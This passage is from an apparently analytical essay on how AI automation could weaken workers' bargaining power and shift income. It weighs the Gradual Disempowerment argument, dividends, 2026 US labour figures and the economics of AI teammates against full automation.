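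*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extended the argument about bargaining power from employers to whole societies. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. This gives people some influence even where their formal rights are weak, because a ruler who loses their cooperation also loses revenue and soldiers. If AI filled all these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it. People might find this drift hard to resist, because companies and countries that limited their use of AI would fall behind those that didn't.

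Governments that live on oil money offer a partial comparison. Many of them rely little on their citizens' taxes and give them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that institutions can keep serving people whose work they don't need, at least when those institutions were already strong. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its schools, hospitals and army, though, so it hasn't faced the full test that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

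Dividends don't fully replace the bargaining power that workers have because they can stop working if their employer breaks a promise. People who live on a dividend have nothing to withhold if it is cut. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016, when the state was short of money. A legal right to the payment would give people more protection, but they would still depend on courts and elections to enforce it.

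### What the US figures can show

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is well below the 10.2% in the Citrini story, but it doesn't refute the story, because the worst losses in it come later.

The figures for office work are weaker. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had never hired most of the missing workers. A slowdown in hiring may hardly show up in a count of layoffs, but it can still leave young people without a first job.

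International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers' share was below half. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter. According to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), the latest upward revision reflected consumer spending and investment in AI.

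None of this shows how much AI has contributed. The white-collar decline began in 2023, after interest rates had risen sharply and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A pre-pandemic trend may also be a poor guide to how many office jobs there would have been without AI. The decline in workers' share of income probably has older causes. Lichtenberg reports that the economic historian Robert Allen thinks US and British wages have lagged behind growth since the early 1970s. Allen compares this to the "Engels' pause" of the early Industrial Revolution, when output per person in Britain rose while wages stagnated.

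The number of layoffs that companies blame on AI is an unreliable measure of the jobs lost to it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, and the count misses jobs that were left unfilled. Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction jobs were 319,000 above trend. These jobs don't simply offset the losses, since they may go to different people and last only while the building continues.

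The figures so far are also consistent with both sides of the dispute about demand. Albrecht would expect strong investment alongside a falling share of income for workers if owners spend or invest what they earn. The model by Fornaro and Wolf predicts the same pattern for the early years, before investment slows and weak spending by workers starts to matter.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of a layoff trap would be shrinking profits during mass layoffs. According to Lichtenberg, analysts at the Bank of America Institute found in February 2026 that profits were rising relative to wages. So the trap hasn't appeared in the national figures, though it could still affect industries with many small competitors.

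### When a teammate replaces four colleagues

The need for customers is a weak reason to design AI as a teammate. Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters, and an AI teammate lets each of them handle five times as many claims. Cheaper handling doesn't lead to more claims, so the insurer now needs only 20 adjusters. Full automation would remove those 20 too, but the other 80 lose the same wages either way, and the shops where they spent those wages lose the same sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Devin, a coding agent that reportedly lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team, as an example of the automation they model.

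AI teammates eliminate fewer jobs where lower prices attract many more customers. A software company whose engineers become five times as productive could keep all of them if it sold five times as much software. If its sales only doubled, it would need 40 of every 100 engineers. A fully automated rival would need none however much it sold, so keeping a person in each job lets employment rise with sales in a way that full automation does not.

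A government that wants to keep people buying can do so more directly with transfers, shared ownership or wage subsidies. It could then let companies automate a job when AI does it better, without having to preserve work that adds nothing. The Okafors need money to repair their kitchen, and a dividend would pay for that as well as a wage would.

Bargaining power is a better reason to keep people involved in the work, but using AI as a teammate doesn't guarantee that they'll have it. The 20 remaining adjusters might have a lot if they were the only people who knew which claims the AI gets wrong. They would have much less if the insurer could replace any of them with one of the 80 it had just laid off.
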